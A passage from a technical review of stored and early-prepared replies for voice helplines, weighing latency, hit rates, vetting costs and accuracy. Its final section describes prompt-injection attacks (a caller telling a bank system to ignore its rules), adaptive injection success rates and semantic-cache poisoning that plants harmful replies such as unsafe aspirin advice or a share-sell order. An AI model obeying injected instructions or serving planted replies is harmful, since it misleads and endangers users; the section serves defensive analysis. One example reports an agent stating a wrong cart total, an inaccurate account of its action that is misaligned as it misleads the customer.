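|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (Wikipedia passages) | 18.0% | 22.5% | 0.086 s | 17.3% |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 8.0% | 11.0% | 0.111 s | 8.8% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 5.0% | 8.0% | 0.396 s | 7.5% |

The variety measures increased coverage on all three sets, but more than three quarters of the test questions still had no close match, even with at least 250 stored questions per document.

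Park and colleagues calculate the average wait, which they call effective latency, as

effective latency = h · s + (1 − h) · L

where h is the hit rate, s is the search time and L is the time the live model takes. On SQuAD, h was 0.225 and s about 0.02 seconds, and the reported reduction implies that L was about 0.104 seconds. The formula gives 0.225 × 0.02 + 0.775 × 0.104 = 0.085 seconds, which agrees with the published 0.086 apart from rounding. The 17.3% reduction therefore amounts to less than 0.02 seconds, which no caller would notice.

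Pre-generated replies can save more time when the live model is slower. In the freight negotiations, the language model took almost 0.7 seconds to deliver the first piece of its answer. With StorInfer's best hit rate and search time, the average would fall to about 0.55 seconds, because between a fifth and a quarter of callers would hear a reply 0.68 seconds sooner and the rest would wait as long as before.

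*PerCache* (2026) applies a similar idea to phones, by predicting a user's next questions and filling the store in advance.

### Higher coverage at a lower threshold

Developers can raise StorInfer's hit rate by accepting looser matches. Park and colleagues tried this on SQuAD and scored the answers by how closely their wording resembled reference answers.

| Setting | Hit rate | Word overlap (F1) | Longest shared word sequence (ROUGE-L) | Similarity of embeddings (BERTScore) |
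|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.9 | 22.5% | 0.570 | 0.586 | 0.458 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 69.0% | 0.446 | 0.463 | 0.353 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 93.0% | 0.389 | 0.404 | 0.308 |
| Live Llama 3.1 8B | none | 0.589 | 0.598 | 0.439 |
| Live Llama 3.2 1B | none | 0.307 | 0.332 | 0.305 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the store answers 93% of questions and the effective latency falls to about 0.026 seconds, a quarter of the live model's. Word overlap is a third lower than the live model's. The latency formula counts every hit as a success, so the loosest threshold looks best.

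Park and colleagues point out that even these answers score higher than those of the 1B model, which might be all that a small device can run. That is a reasonable argument for using them on such a device but a poor one for using them at a bank, because Kulkarni and colleagues used the same embedding model at a slightly stricter threshold and found that only 2% to 4% of hits fitted the question. Their messages were more varied than questions about a fixed set of documents, so StorInfer's share of suitable hits is probably higher, but nobody has measured it.

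Park and colleagues describe the quality at a setting of 0.9 as comparable to live generation. If the averages in the table cover all questions, the live model wrote more than three quarters of the answers at that setting. The stored answers would then have scored about 0.50 for word overlap, assuming the live answers scored their usual 0.589.

None of these scores measures factual error. Suppose the reference answer is "You can cancel until midnight on the day before payment." An answer that replaces "before" with "of" gives the wrong deadline but gets a word overlap of 0.9, because nine of its ten words match. A correct answer, such as "The cut-off is 23:59 the previous evening", scores far lower. Park and colleagues did not check whether the stored answers were true, so their results show how often and how fast a store can reply, but not whether it prevents hallucination.

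A threshold also has to suit the embedding model. When Kulkarni and colleagues kept their threshold of 0.55 but switched to the embedding model gte-base, the hit rate rose to 100%. Under gte-base, even randomly paired questions had an average similarity of 0.69 to 0.76, so every question matched something. Judged by hit rate alone, this would have looked like a great improvement. Standard tests of embedding models may not reveal such problems. Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, found that the models with the best scores on a common ranking measure were often the worst in operation, because that measure does not assess whether a fixed threshold works.

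### Waiting times under different designs

StorInfer avoids delaying users on a miss by starting the live model every time. A system that searches first saves that computing but adds the search time to every miss. Wang and colleagues calculate when this is worthwhile. They assume that a search in a remote database takes 30 milliseconds and that fetching a reply after a hit takes another 5. If the live model takes T milliseconds, the store lowers the average wait only when

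h > 30 / (T − 5)

The hit rate must exceed 15.4% for a model that takes 200 milliseconds and 6.1% for one that takes 500 milliseconds. If the index is in the server's own memory and a search takes 2 milliseconds, the required hit rates fall to 1.0% and 0.4%.

A response bank with a few hundred entries easily fits in memory, so its search time hardly matters. Kulkarni and colleagues searched 499,000 embeddings exhaustively in 17.4 milliseconds. An approximate method took 0.52 milliseconds and found the nearest entry 98.9% of the time. Computing the new question's embedding and deciding whether to use the match can take longer than the search. *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2026) includes both steps in its estimate of 39 to 83 milliseconds for a cache hit, less than a tenth of the time a call to GPT-4o-mini takes. One online method with a limited store reduced the estimated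 average wait by 15% to 20% on a set of task-oriented conversations.

Storing documents instead of replies saves much less time. *VoiceAgentRAG* (2026) describes a voice agent that predicts which documents it will need next and fetches them early. This saves 112 milliseconds of retrieval, but the language model still takes 500 to 8,000 milliseconds to write the answer.

On a busy service, stored replies can also shorten the wait for users whose questions miss. Each hit removes a request from the live model's queue, so the other requests start sooner. Cui and colleagues measured this by sending 2,000 chat prompts to a model running on one graphics card, at up to 1.1 times the rate it could handle. Their system, Surplus, answered 483 prompts (24%) from the store and cut the average wait by 31.6%. vCache answered 16% and cut the average wait by 23.7%. Both reductions are larger than the corresponding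 hit rates because the shorter queue also reduced L in the effective-latency formula. A helpline might see the same effect during an outage, when many customers call with the same question.

### InstCache: listing the most likely messages

InstCache, the system that Zou and colleagues built, predicts messages from earlier messages instead of from documents. They trained Llama 3 8B on past user messages until it could estimate how likely a user was to write any given text. The probability of a whole message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Because these products are tiny, InstCache uses the negative log-likelihood:

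NLL = −ln(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)

If a message has three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the probability of the message is their product, 0.01, and its negative log-likelihood (NLL) is 4.6. A less likely message has a higher NLL.

The developer chooses a limit, σ, and InstCache lists every message whose NLL is no higher. It starts with an empty message and adds one token at a time, trying every possible token at each step. Adding a token can never lower the NLL, so the program abandons a branch as soon as its NLL exceeds σ. A branch that reaches the end-of-message token within the limit becomes a stored message. At run time, the system uses a stored answer only if the user's message matches a stored one exactly. Exact matching takes almost no time and avoids false hits between differently worded questions, but a user who adds "please" gets no stored answer unless that version is also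 on the list.

Zou and colleagues can predict the hit rate before building the store by computing the NLL of each message in a recent sample and finding the share at or below σ. If 7% of the sample qualifies, the store should answer about 7% of future messages. The predictions were close to the hit rates they later measured. The method relies on people continuing to ask similar things. When they trained the model on six months of WildChat and tested it on later months, the hit rate declined gradually.

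| Collection | σ | Hit rate | Stored messages | Disk space | Time to list the messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 15 | 2.7% | 34,440 | 0.08 GB | 3 minutes |
| WildChat | 21 | 8.2% | 18.7 million | 45 GB | 9.9 hours |
| LMSYS | 15 | 9.6% | 97,910 | 0.27 GB | 3 minutes |
| LMSYS | 21 | 20.1% | 30.2 million | 70 GB | 5.6 hours |
| ShareGPT | 21 | 5.0% | 14.7 million | 30 GB | 8 hours |
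| Moss | 20 | 23.4% | 27.6 million | 79 GB | 3 hours |

These tests cover only opening messages of fewer than 128 tokens. Moss consists of synthetic conversations, so its high hit rate is weak evidence about real users. The 8.2% hit rate on WildChat is 2.3 times what a store of past messages could have achieved.

The store grows much faster than its hit rate. On WildChat, each increase of 1 in σ almost tripled the number of messages but raised the hit rate by only 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points. If the pattern continued, a hit rate of about 9% would require more than 50 million messages. The store grows this quickly because a higher σ admits more tokens at every position. Going from three plausible tokens to four at each of eight positions, for example, raises the number of possible messages from 6,561 to 65,536.

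Zou and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this growth. They assume that the probability of the i-th most likely next token is roughly proportional to 1/i^α. The number of messages of length L within the limit is then

N ≈ e^(σ/α) · (σ/α)^(L − 1) / (L − 1)!

The first factor makes the number grow at least exponentially with σ, and the second makes it grow even faster for messages of more than one token. A model trained on one bank's calls would presumably concentrate its probability on fewer messages, so a smaller store might cover more of them, but Zou and colleagues did not test a narrow service.

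The preparation times, measured on three A100 graphics processors, cover only listing the messages. Zou and colleagues generated answers for 5,000 sampled messages per store and estimated the total size from the answers' average length. At StorInfer's fastest rate of 0.3 seconds per pair, answering all 18.7 million WildChat messages would take about 65 days on one graphics processor. Reviewing the answers at 38 seconds each, the speed at which Pardos and colleagues checked mathematics hints, would take one person more than 100 working years.

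### Krites: getting more use from vetted answers

Vetting is slow, so it makes sense to use each vetted answer as often as possible. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Krites, an Apple system designed to do this. Krites has a vetted tier of answers prepared and checked in advance, and an unvetted tier of answers that the live system wrote for earlier users.

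For each question, Krites looks first in the vetted tier and then in the unvetted tier, with a similarity threshold for each. If neither has a match, the live system writes an answer and Krites stores it in the unvetted tier. Unlike an ordinary semantic cache, Krites also uses a language model to check, after a question misses the vetted tier, whether the closest vetted answer would have suited it. If so, Krites copies that answer into the unvetted tier under the user's wording, replacing any live answer there.

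In one example, a user asks "What's the word on my dog having honey?" and the vetted tier has an answer to "Can my dog have honey?" The similarity between the questions is too low for a match, so this user gets a live or unvetted answer. The judge then approves the vetted answer for the new wording, and the next person who asks in similar words receives it. The judge works outside the response path, so no user has to wait for it.

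Singh and colleagues simulated Krites on two of the vCache benchmarks. They used the first 20% of requests to choose common questions for the vetted tier and tested on the other 80%. With thresholds alone, vetted answers served 8.2% of conversational requests and 2.2% of searches. With Krites, those shares rose to 19.4% and 8.6%, so about four fifths of conversational requests still received unvetted text. The overall hit rate stayed the same because the additional vetted answers replaced unvetted stored ones. This should reduce errors if vetting works, but the simulation could not test that because it recorded only which questions could share an answer.

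The simulated judge was also perfect, because it took its decisions from the benchmark's labels. To test whether a real judge could be nearly as accurate, Singh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a sample of 100 pairs that people had judged, and it agreed with the human judgments on 99. The 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate of disagreement is about 4.7%.

Even a small error rate can matter if most of the pairs are unsuitable. Suppose 90% of pairs are unsuitable, and the judge wrongly approves 2% of those while approving every suitable pair. Out of 1,000 pairs, it approves 100 suitable ones and 18 unsuitable ones, so 15% of the copied answers don't fit their questions. Singh and colleagues estimate the added error by multiplying the share of requests served by copied answers by the judge's false-approval rate. This gives a safe bound only if that rate is the share of approvals that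 are wrong (15% here) rather than the share of unsuitable pairs that are approved (2%). They don't report how many of their 100 pairs were unsuitable, so we can't tell from their sample how realistic this example is.

Even a perfect judge doesn't make the whole system safe. Cui and colleagues ran Krites with a perfect judge on five streams of prompts and three error limits. It stayed within the limit in only 6 of 15 combinations, and at worst made 2.9 times the permitted errors. The judge reviews only questions that miss the vetted tier, so Krites still serves matches above the threshold unchecked. Every approved wording also becomes a new entry that a later question can match wrongly. Singh and colleagues did not design Krites to keep to an error limit, though.

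The judge could also require a lot of computation. In the simulation, about 92% of conversational requests missed the vetted tier, and all of these were eligible for judging. Krites gave vetted answers to an additional 11.2% of requests, so it needed about eight judgements for each additional vetted answer. For searches, it needed about 15. A real system could judge fewer pairs by skipping repeats and very dissimilar questions, though skipping dissimilar questions would lose some suitable answers.

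### Preparation costs and saved calls

None of the three projects measured the full cost of a vetted response bank.

| Cost or saving | Measured | Not measured by any of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | StorInfer: 0.3 to 0.6 s per pair | InstCache: answering all listed messages |
| Storage | StorInfer: 830 MB for 150,000 pairs | InstCache: actual size with all answers |
| Vetting | Nothing | Time or money per entry, and false entries that pass |
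| Re-vetting | Nothing | How often entries need it, and what each review costs |
| Background judging | Krites: a formula without prices | Cost per additional vetted answer |
| Live calls saved | StorInfer and InstCache: hit rates in tests | Savings on a real helpline |

Generation and storage are cheap at StorInfer's scale. Generating its 150,000 pairs took between 12.5 and 25 hours of computing, which would cost at most $75 if a graphics processor rents for $3 an hour. Human review at 38 seconds per pair would take about 1,580 hours, or $63,000 at $40 an hour. An automated check at 20 seconds per pair would take about 830 hours of machine time, or $2,500 at the same rental price. These prices are illustrative, but human review would be by far the largest cost at any plausible prices.

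Re-vetting adds to this whenever the facts change, and changing facts also limit how many rare questions a bank can safely cover. If a bank stores at least 250 questions per document, revising one document could mean rereading 250 replies, which takes more than two and a half hours. Krites also copies vetted answers into a second tier, so if a reviewer corrects the original, an old copy can remain in use until the system deletes it. Storing a link to the vetted entry instead of a copy would avoid this.

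The savings depend on how much computation a hit replaces. StorInfer starts the live model on every question, so a hit saves only the computation that remains when the search finishes. Cheema and colleagues estimate larger savings from TweakLLM, in which a small model rewrites a stored answer to fit each new question. If the small model costs a twenty-fifth as much as the large one, they estimate that the total cost falls to 61% of the original on WildChat and 35% on LMSYS. However, the user receives a rewritten answer that nobody has checked, even if someone had vetted the stored one.

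For a bank of whole vetted replies, let n be the number of entries, k the number of reviews per entry each year, v the cost of one review and c the cost of a live call. The saved calls pay for the reviewing only if the number of hits per year exceeds

n · k · v / c

If the bank has 300 entries, each takes 38 seconds to review every month at $40 an hour, and a live call costs one cent, the bank needs about 152,000 hits a year to break even. A service with 700 questions a day and a hit rate of 40% gets about 102,000. It would save roughly $1,000 a year on live calls and spend $1,500 on reviewing, so the bank would be worth the difference only if it prevented enough errors or saved callers enough time.

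## Trials of replies prepared while the user is speaking

When a question is too rare to justify writing and repeatedly reviewing a stored reply, a system can prepare one during the call from what the user has said so far. Suppose a customer says "How do I cancel a scheduled..." The system predicts that the next word will be "payment", has a language model answer the whole question, and holds the answer until the customer stops speaking. It then compares its prediction with the actual words. If they are close enough, it plays the answer at once. Otherwise, it generates a new one.

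Most developers of systems that prepare replies while the user is speaking wanted to shorten the wait for a reply, and few measured whether the replies were true. Their results still matter for preventing errors, because a reply that is ready early could be checked before the user hears it.

### Guessing what the user will say

*Investigation of look-ahead techniques to improve response time in spoken dialogue system* (Ohagi, Mizumoto and Yoshikawa, 2024) describes a system that starts preparing replies before the user speaks. Its look-ahead module gives GPT-3.5-turbo the conversation so far and asks it to predict several things the user might say next and write a reply to each. For example, after asking how a tourist will travel, the system might prepare one reply for "I'll go by car" and another for "I'll go by train". If the tourist then says "A car, I guess", a matching module looks for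 the closest prediction, as a response bank looks for a stored question.

The researchers tested the design on recorded Japanese conversations. In one set, a robot acted as a travel agent, and 91% of its turns were questions. With three predictions per turn, the system found a match for 15 of 67 user turns (22%). In open-ended chat, where users led the conversation, it matched 59 of 800 (7%). Asking for twenty predictions instead of three produced no more matches. When it found a match, the system spent 8 milliseconds or less on the comparison instead of roughly a second generating a reply.

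Annotators found 89% of the matched travel replies natural, but only 71% of those in open-ended chat. In one chat, the system predicted that the user would ask whether climbing Mount Fuji was difficult. The user instead asked whether the system wanted to climb it, and the system gave its prepared reply that the mountain can be tough for beginners, a false hit like those in a response bank. Ohagi and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy.

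*Dialogue Response Prefetching Based on Semantic Similarity and Prediction Confidence* (Mori, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts predicting once the user has begun to speak. After each word, a language model completes the sentence, and a smaller model estimates the probability that the completion will mean nearly the same as what the user ends up saying. Once that probability is high enough, the system prepares a reply. The table shows results for spoken English conversations. Each row gives the standard used to judge its predictions.

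| Similarity required | Reply prepared, prediction good | Reply prepared, prediction bad | No reply prepared | Head start when good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 14% | 18% | 67% | 0.09 s |
| 0.95 | 18% | 21% | 61% | 0.42 s |
| 0.75 | 26% | 19% | 55% | 1.06 s |

A head start is not the same as time saved. Let D be the head start, E the time needed to detect that the user has finished, and R the time needed to produce a reply. After a good prediction the user waits

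max(E, R − D)

and after a bad one, or none, E + R. With illustrative values of 0.3 seconds for E and 0.9 for R, a good prediction at the loosest standard cuts the wait from 1.2 seconds to 0.3. Averaged over all turns, the wait falls only to about 0.97 seconds, because three quarters of turns gain nothing.

The looser standard also accepts more risk. Mori and colleagues reasonably count "What is the weather" as a good prediction of "What is the weather like today?", but "How do I cancel a payment" is also very similar to "How do I cancel a payment to Japan", and the imaginary bank may have a different deadline for cancelling payments to Japan. Raters gave the prepared English replies 4.17 out of 5 for naturalness, against 4.25 for replies to the full sentence. The researchers did not test whether the replies were true, and they used perfect transcripts instead of a speech recogniser's output.

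### Revising a draft as more words arrive

*PredGen* (Li and Grover, 2025) describes a system that drafts a reply after the user's first few words and checks the draft again whenever more words arrive. It keeps the opening words that still fit and rewrites the rest. It also turns the first sentence into speech in advance. In tests on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, the whole first sentence was ready to play in 10% to 14% of turns. In most other turns, the system could keep part of it.

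The strictest check accepts a drafted token only if the model would still choose it given the longer question, so the finished text is identical to what live generation would have produced. A looser check accepts any token among the model's three most likely choices. Suppose the bank's draft reads "until midnight on the day of payment", and the full question makes "before" the most likely word after "day" and "of" the second most likely. The strict check would replace "of", but the looser one would accept it and leave the wrong deadline in the reply.

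Li and Grover measured the delay before the first sound. They also measured the share of answers the model got right on two sets of questions with definite answers.

| Test | Live generation | Strict check | Top-three check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS chat prompts | 0.73 s | 0.37 s | 0.26 s |
| MT-Bench conversations | 1.23 s | 0.76 s | 0.61 s |
| GSM8K mathematics | 1.56 s, 83% right | 1.37 s, 83% right | 0.63 s, 80% right |
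| MMLU-Pro general knowledge | 1.67 s, 50% right | 1.12 s, 50% right | 0.36 s, 50% right |

The drop in mathematics amounts to three questions out of 100, so it may be due to chance. The unchanged figures for the strict check are more informative, because they follow from the design. Like vCache, the check tests whether a reply agrees with the live model, not whether it is true. *Decode Before You Hear* (2026) reports a 73% cut in the delay before a response, with output almost identical to ordinary generation. Its method does not test for truth either, so both methods still deliver the model's errors, only sooner.

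### Looking up facts before the question ends

A system can also gather evidence while the user is speaking. Arora, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stream RAG* with spoken factual questions. On recordings of human speakers, the speech model Qwen2.5-7B answered 13.1% of questions correctly from memory and 26.9% when it could search the web and a database. Searching raised the delay before its first output from 1.24 to 5.40 seconds. When the model began searching during the question, the delay fell to 3.60 seconds and accuracy rose to 37.4%. The researchers had also trained this version to search and use the results, which probably explains the rise in accuracy better than the early start does.

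Early searches can misjudge the question. Partway through "Who founded Rare Beauty in 2019?", one version searched for the founder of Red Bull and did not search again. The researchers then included wrong earlier searches in the training data so that the model would learn to recover. Another version needs no training and uses the results of an early web search only if the top five documents are the same as those for the complete question. This check can catch a misjudged question, but it doesn't detect whether the documents themselves are misleading.

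Zhang, Fu and colleagues measured hallucination directly in *Heartbeat Thinking* (2026). Every half second, their system gives the latest partial transcript to a model that can start searches or other tool calls. When the user finishes, another model writes the reply, using the results that have arrived and still apply. In 100 recordings full of hesitations and corrections, the system completed 51% of the necessary tool calls early enough to reuse their results. The average wait for the final answer was 4.39 seconds, compared with 8.08 seconds for the fastest of three systems that started only after the user finished.

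The researchers also gave all four systems 1,312 spoken factual questions, with the same model writing the replies.

| System | Correct | Missing | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-Speech (waits) | 56.5% | 12.0% | 31.6% |
| Pipecat (waits) | 56.9% | 12.0% | 31.1% |
| LiveKit (waits) | 59.5% | 12.9% | 27.7% |
| Heartbeat Thinking | 55.5% | 16.8% | 27.7% |

Early preparation did not reduce hallucinations compared with LiveKit, and it gave fewer correct answers. When two other models wrote the replies, its hallucination rate was 0.4 percentage points higher than LiveKit's with one model and 2.7 points lower with the other. These are the most direct measurements of whether early preparation makes answers more truthful, and they show no consistent improvement.

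Search results can also become outdated before the user finishes a sentence. In 4 of the 100 recordings, the answer relied on wrong or outdated results even though the system had made a correct tool call. One customer wanted a coffee maker for at most $50. Before hearing the budget, the system put a $99.99 model in the cart, then found one for $40. It said it had added the cheaper one but gave the old total. A bank that prepares replies this way should look up information early but wait until the customer has finished speaking to send or cancel a payment.

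The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) proposes testing for such failures with a request in which the user pauses while the agent prepares a plan, then adds a phrase that makes the plan wrong. Reports of average time saved would be more informative if they included results from this test.

### Speaking before the full reply exists

Some systems start speaking before the full reply is written. In *RelayS2S* (Mai and Liang, 2026), a small, fast speech model drafts the first five words when the user's turn ends, and a verifier scores the draft in about 10 milliseconds. If the draft passes, the synthesiser speaks those words, which takes about two seconds, while a slower and better model writes the continuation. Otherwise, the slower model writes the entire reply.

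On 2,000 turns with real users' voices, the verifier passed 70.7% of drafts. With GPT-4.1 as the slower model, the average delay before the first words were ready for the synthesiser fell from 748 to 269 milliseconds. Human annotators judged 17.5% of the drafts to be bad openings. The verifier rejected 78% of these, but 76 of the 1,414 drafts it passed were bad openings.

The slower model has instructions to correct a bad opening mid-sentence, with words such as "wait, I mean". It produced an acceptable reply in 48 of the 76 cases. In the other 28 (about 2% of the turns with an early opening), both the opening and the full reply were poor. Even when the model corrects itself successfully, a customer who hears "Yes, you can cancel today" may stop listening before the correction.

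The verifier judges an opening from the fast model's internal states and uncertainty about each word, without access to the bank's rules. It was trained on examples of openings that did or didn't make sense in context. "The Eiffel Tower, built in" counts as sensible because a good continuation is still possible, but adding "1923" would make it a bad opening. Mai and Liang did not measure factual accuracy separately. An AI judge combined it with relevance, helpfulness and clarity in one score, which fell from 4.70 to 4.67 out of 5. The share of low-quality replies rose from 9.8% to 10.9%. Mai and Liang advise against using the system for medical, legal or mental-health conversations without further safeguards, such as limiting early speech to openings with no substance.

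In *SayWhen*, Huang, Su and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for choosing what to say early. Suppose a shopper has asked the system to check an order but hasn't finished the sentence, which could end with a question about tracking, returning, exchanging or cancelling it. A language model writes four possible endings with a plan for each, and software looks for a step that all four plans share. Here every plan starts with looking up the order, so the system can say "I'll pull up the order" before it knows what the shopper wants. It waits at least 0.4 seconds before saying the phrase and cancels it if new words change the request.

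The researchers tested this on 72 unfinished requests, each with four possible endings. The system spoke early and suited the request in 6.0% of cases, and it never said anything that conflicted with a request. Using only the most likely ending raised the share to 8.2% but produced some conflicts. The main obstacle was planning time, which had a median of 1.6 seconds. With instant planning, the share would have been 22.2%. A hand-written rule covering five kinds of order request reached 31.7% without any conflicts.

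In 30 simulated shopping calls, the system used only the hand-written rule and a phrase synthesised in advance. It spoke early in 22 calls, 21 of them without conflict. In those 22 calls, the phrase began an average of 1.5 seconds before the shopper finished, which Huang and colleagues note is overlap, not time saved. The system completed 16 of the 30 tasks, the same number as when it waited. The researchers measured whether early speech suited the request, but not whether the later answers were true.

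### Opening phrases that state no facts

An opening such as "I'll pull up the order" carries little risk because it makes almost no factual claims. It can be awkward or unnecessary, but it cannot give a customer the wrong deadline. It also doesn't restrict what the system says next, so a checked reply can follow it whatever the facts turn out to be.

In *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation*, Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira (2026) tried such phrases on visitors to a Japanese shopping mall. For three days in January 2026, a small robot gave directions in one of three ways, assigned at random times. It went straight to its answer, first used a stock filler such as "I see", or first used a phrase fitted to the visitor's request. If a visitor said that McDonald's would be nice, the robot could begin with "The burger shop, ..." A language model wrote the fitted phrases, which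 could have at most ten Japanese characters and could not add information, state facts definitively, agree strongly or make suggestions.

| Condition | Responses | Average delay before first words | Average pause before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opening phrase | 205 | 2.45 s | none |
| Stock filler | 188 | 0.94 s | 0.74 s |
| Fitted phrase | 251 | 1.15 s | 0.43 s |

The fitted phrases began slightly later than the fillers but left a shorter silence before the answer. In 58% of cases, the robot could start preparing the phrase before the visitor finished speaking. The answer did not necessarily come sooner. In the last row, the delay and the pause add up to 1.58 seconds, so a phrase lasting more than about 0.9 seconds would have made the answer start later than with no phrase.

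The researchers judged 20 of the 251 fitted phrases to be breakdowns, mostly fragments and vague questions. One visitor asked where the clothes shop Uniqlo was, and the robot began with "Are you looking for something?" That is annoying but does not misdirect the visitor. Visitors' ratings of pacing, naturalness, appropriateness and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the conditions. With only 30 questionnaires per condition, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. It did not measure whether the directions were correct.

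The ban on agreement matters as much as the ban on facts, because if a customer asks whether they can still cancel a payment today, "Sure" already answers the question. "Let me check that payment" is safer, and a bank needs so few such phrases that an employee can approve them all in an afternoon.

### How much checking fits into the time gained

The system can check a reply only in the time left after writing it. In the worked example based on the results of Mori and colleagues, the loosest standard gives a head start of 1.06 seconds, and detecting the end of the turn adds 0.3. Writing the reply takes 0.9 seconds, which leaves 0.46 for checking. At a required similarity of 0.95, the system has only 0.72 seconds in total, so it is still writing the reply when the user expects to hear it.

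Some automated detectors would finish within half a second. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports average times of 60 and 81 milliseconds per response for two of them on a data-centre graphics processor. *PARALLAX* (2026) compares methods for detecting signs of error in a model's internal states. One took 2 milliseconds and scored 0.615, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and the best took 111 milliseconds and scored 0.751. Slower methods weren't always better, as another took 3.4 seconds and scored only 0.545. Consulting sources within that half second is harder, since the tool calls in the study by Arora and colleagues took 3.37 seconds.

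Predicting the user's turn before it begins leaves more time to check replies. In the travel conversations, the robot's shorter turns and the replies to them lasted 14 seconds on average, and writing three predictions with replies took 4 seconds. The remaining 10 seconds would be enough to look up a rule and compare each reply with it. But the predictions matched only 22% of turns, and a helpline that asks "Anything else?" has far less time. Other designs also leave less time. Braun's voice agent starts preparing only after the user falls silent, and it already takes a median of 758 milliseconds from the detected end of the turn to the first audio. In RelayS2S, the five-word opening usually leaves about a second after the slower model has delivered the start of its continuation. A checker could use that second on the continuation, but the user has already heard the opening.

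Even a check that fits in the time available is weaker than vetting before deployment, because no person can take part and developers cannot let it reject replies as freely. Mai and Liang found that a stricter setting would stop 98.6% of bad openings but also discard 72% of good ones.

The checks also have to succeed on every call. Suppose 1,000 bank customers ask about the cancellation deadline, a model drafts a wrong answer for 8% of them, and a fast checker catches 78% of the errors. About 18 customers still hear a wrong deadline, perhaps in 18 different wordings, and the bank doesn't know which customers they are. If the bank stores one reply instead, all 1,000 customers hear the same sentence. A mistake in it would mislead everyone, but because so many people hear it, a reviewer can justify spending an hour on it, and one correction fixes it for every later caller.

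Unlike stored replies, replies prepared during the call can draw on today's rules, the customer's own account and what the customer meant by "it" two turns earlier. A bank could gain some of the speed and still vet its replies by using the early guess to find a stored reply, then confirming the match when the customer finishes. The simulated shopping calls came closest to this, using one phrase prepared in advance and a rule for when to play it.

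## Attack experiments on stored replies

The errors described so far are accidental, but some people deliberately try to make dialogue systems say false or harmful things. A common method is prompt injection, which means giving a language model text that it follows as an instruction against the developer's wishes. For example, a caller might tell the imaginary bank's system to ignore its rules and confirm that customers can cancel on the day of payment. A model that writes its replies live may do so, but a system that can only play stored replies can't, because none of them says this.

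*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) calls this kind of design an action selector, because the model only picks from a fixed list. In one example, a furniture shop's chatbot compares each message with a list of approved requests and carries out a request only if the similarity is high enough. Attackers can still manipulate the embeddings used in the comparison, but they can only trigger another approved request.

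Developers of live systems must rely partly on the model's own resistance to injected instructions. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on web tasks with planted instructions. The original instructions succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise them over up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 31% against Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five. These rates don't apply directly to a helpline, but they show that resisting known attacks gives little assurance against new ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) also found that even the most robust models remain vulnerable.

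### When the protection holds

The protection lasts only while every word the user hears comes from approved text. Falling back on live generation removes it, because an attacker can ask something the bank doesn't cover. Rewriting stored answers, as TweakLLM does, also removes it, because the rewriting model's input includes the attacker's words, and its output may follow instructions in them.

Slots are fairly safe if they accept only dates, amounts or other narrow types of value. These values may be wrong, but they cannot carry a message as free text can. Suppose a bank's system has the template "You received [amount] with the message [reference]." A fraudster could send a customer one cent and use the reference to claim that the account is at risk and give a number to call. The system would read this out in the bank's voice.

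A language model can still select the stored reply, as long as it outputs only the reply's number and ordinary software plays that reply. An injected instruction could then change which reply the caller hears, but not its wording.

### Planting replies in a shared cache

Many semantic caches save each new live reply for later users, so anyone who can ask a question can add an entry without access to the database. An attacker writes a message that makes the live model produce a harmful reply and whose embedding is close to that of a common question. The cache stores the message with the reply, and the next person who asks the common question receives the harmful reply. Ordinary prompt injection by a user affects that user's own conversation, but a shared cache passes the result to other users.

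Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, study a version called key collision, in which the attacker's message means something quite different from the victim's question. They compare embeddings with cryptographic hash functions, which turn a text into a short code. Changing one letter of the text should change the code completely, so that nobody can easily find two texts with the same code. Matching requires similar texts to have similar embeddings, which lets an attacker approach a target question's embedding step by step.

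They also prove a lower bound on false hits. If a stored reply suits a share g of all questions but the system plays it for a larger share h, at least 1 − g/h of those plays are false hits. For example, if a reply suits 2% of questions but is played for 3%, at least a third of its plays are false hits. The bound covers accidental false hits as well as those caused by attacks. It doesn't show how easily an attacker can cause a false hit, which the experiments measured.

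The attacker in these experiments was an ordinary user who could send messages and time the replies, but could not see the embedding model or the similarity threshold. The researchers planted entries in GPTCache and then asked 50 harmless questions. In the more successful version of the attack, 86.9% of questions matched a planted entry and 81.1% returned a reply with the planted behaviour. A less conspicuous version, which tested most messages on a public embedding model first, reached 83.1% and 77.1%. Across the two versions, planted entries matched 78% to 81% of questions on AWS Bedrock's commercial caching service and 87% to 88% on Azure's.

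Keeping the embedding model secret gives only partial protection. Messages prepared for one of four public models still caused a match in 50% to 87% of cases when the cache used another of the four.

A stored reply that triggers an action can do more harm than a false sentence. In tests of agents that call outside tools, the attack cut the share of correct answers from 87% to 3%. In a demonstration with a trading agent, a customer asked about market news, and the agent reused a planted reply that contained an order to sell 5,000 shares.

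Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, planted wrong answers using messages about the target question itself. In one example, the target question is whether a parent can give a child aspirin, and the planted reply is that a low dose is safe. The attacks succeeded on average 82% of the time on AWS, 87% on Alibaba's service and 89% on Azure. GPTCache also returned a planted answer for 96% of paraphrases of its target question when the attacker did not know the system's settings.

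These rates come from test attacks and don't measure how often users receive planted replies. An attacker may have to keep replanting them. GPTCache keeps 1,000 entries by default and discards the oldest, while Alibaba's default setting deletes entries after ten seconds. Wu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that heavy traffic could remove planted entries quickly, but note that even occasional hits can mislead many people over time.

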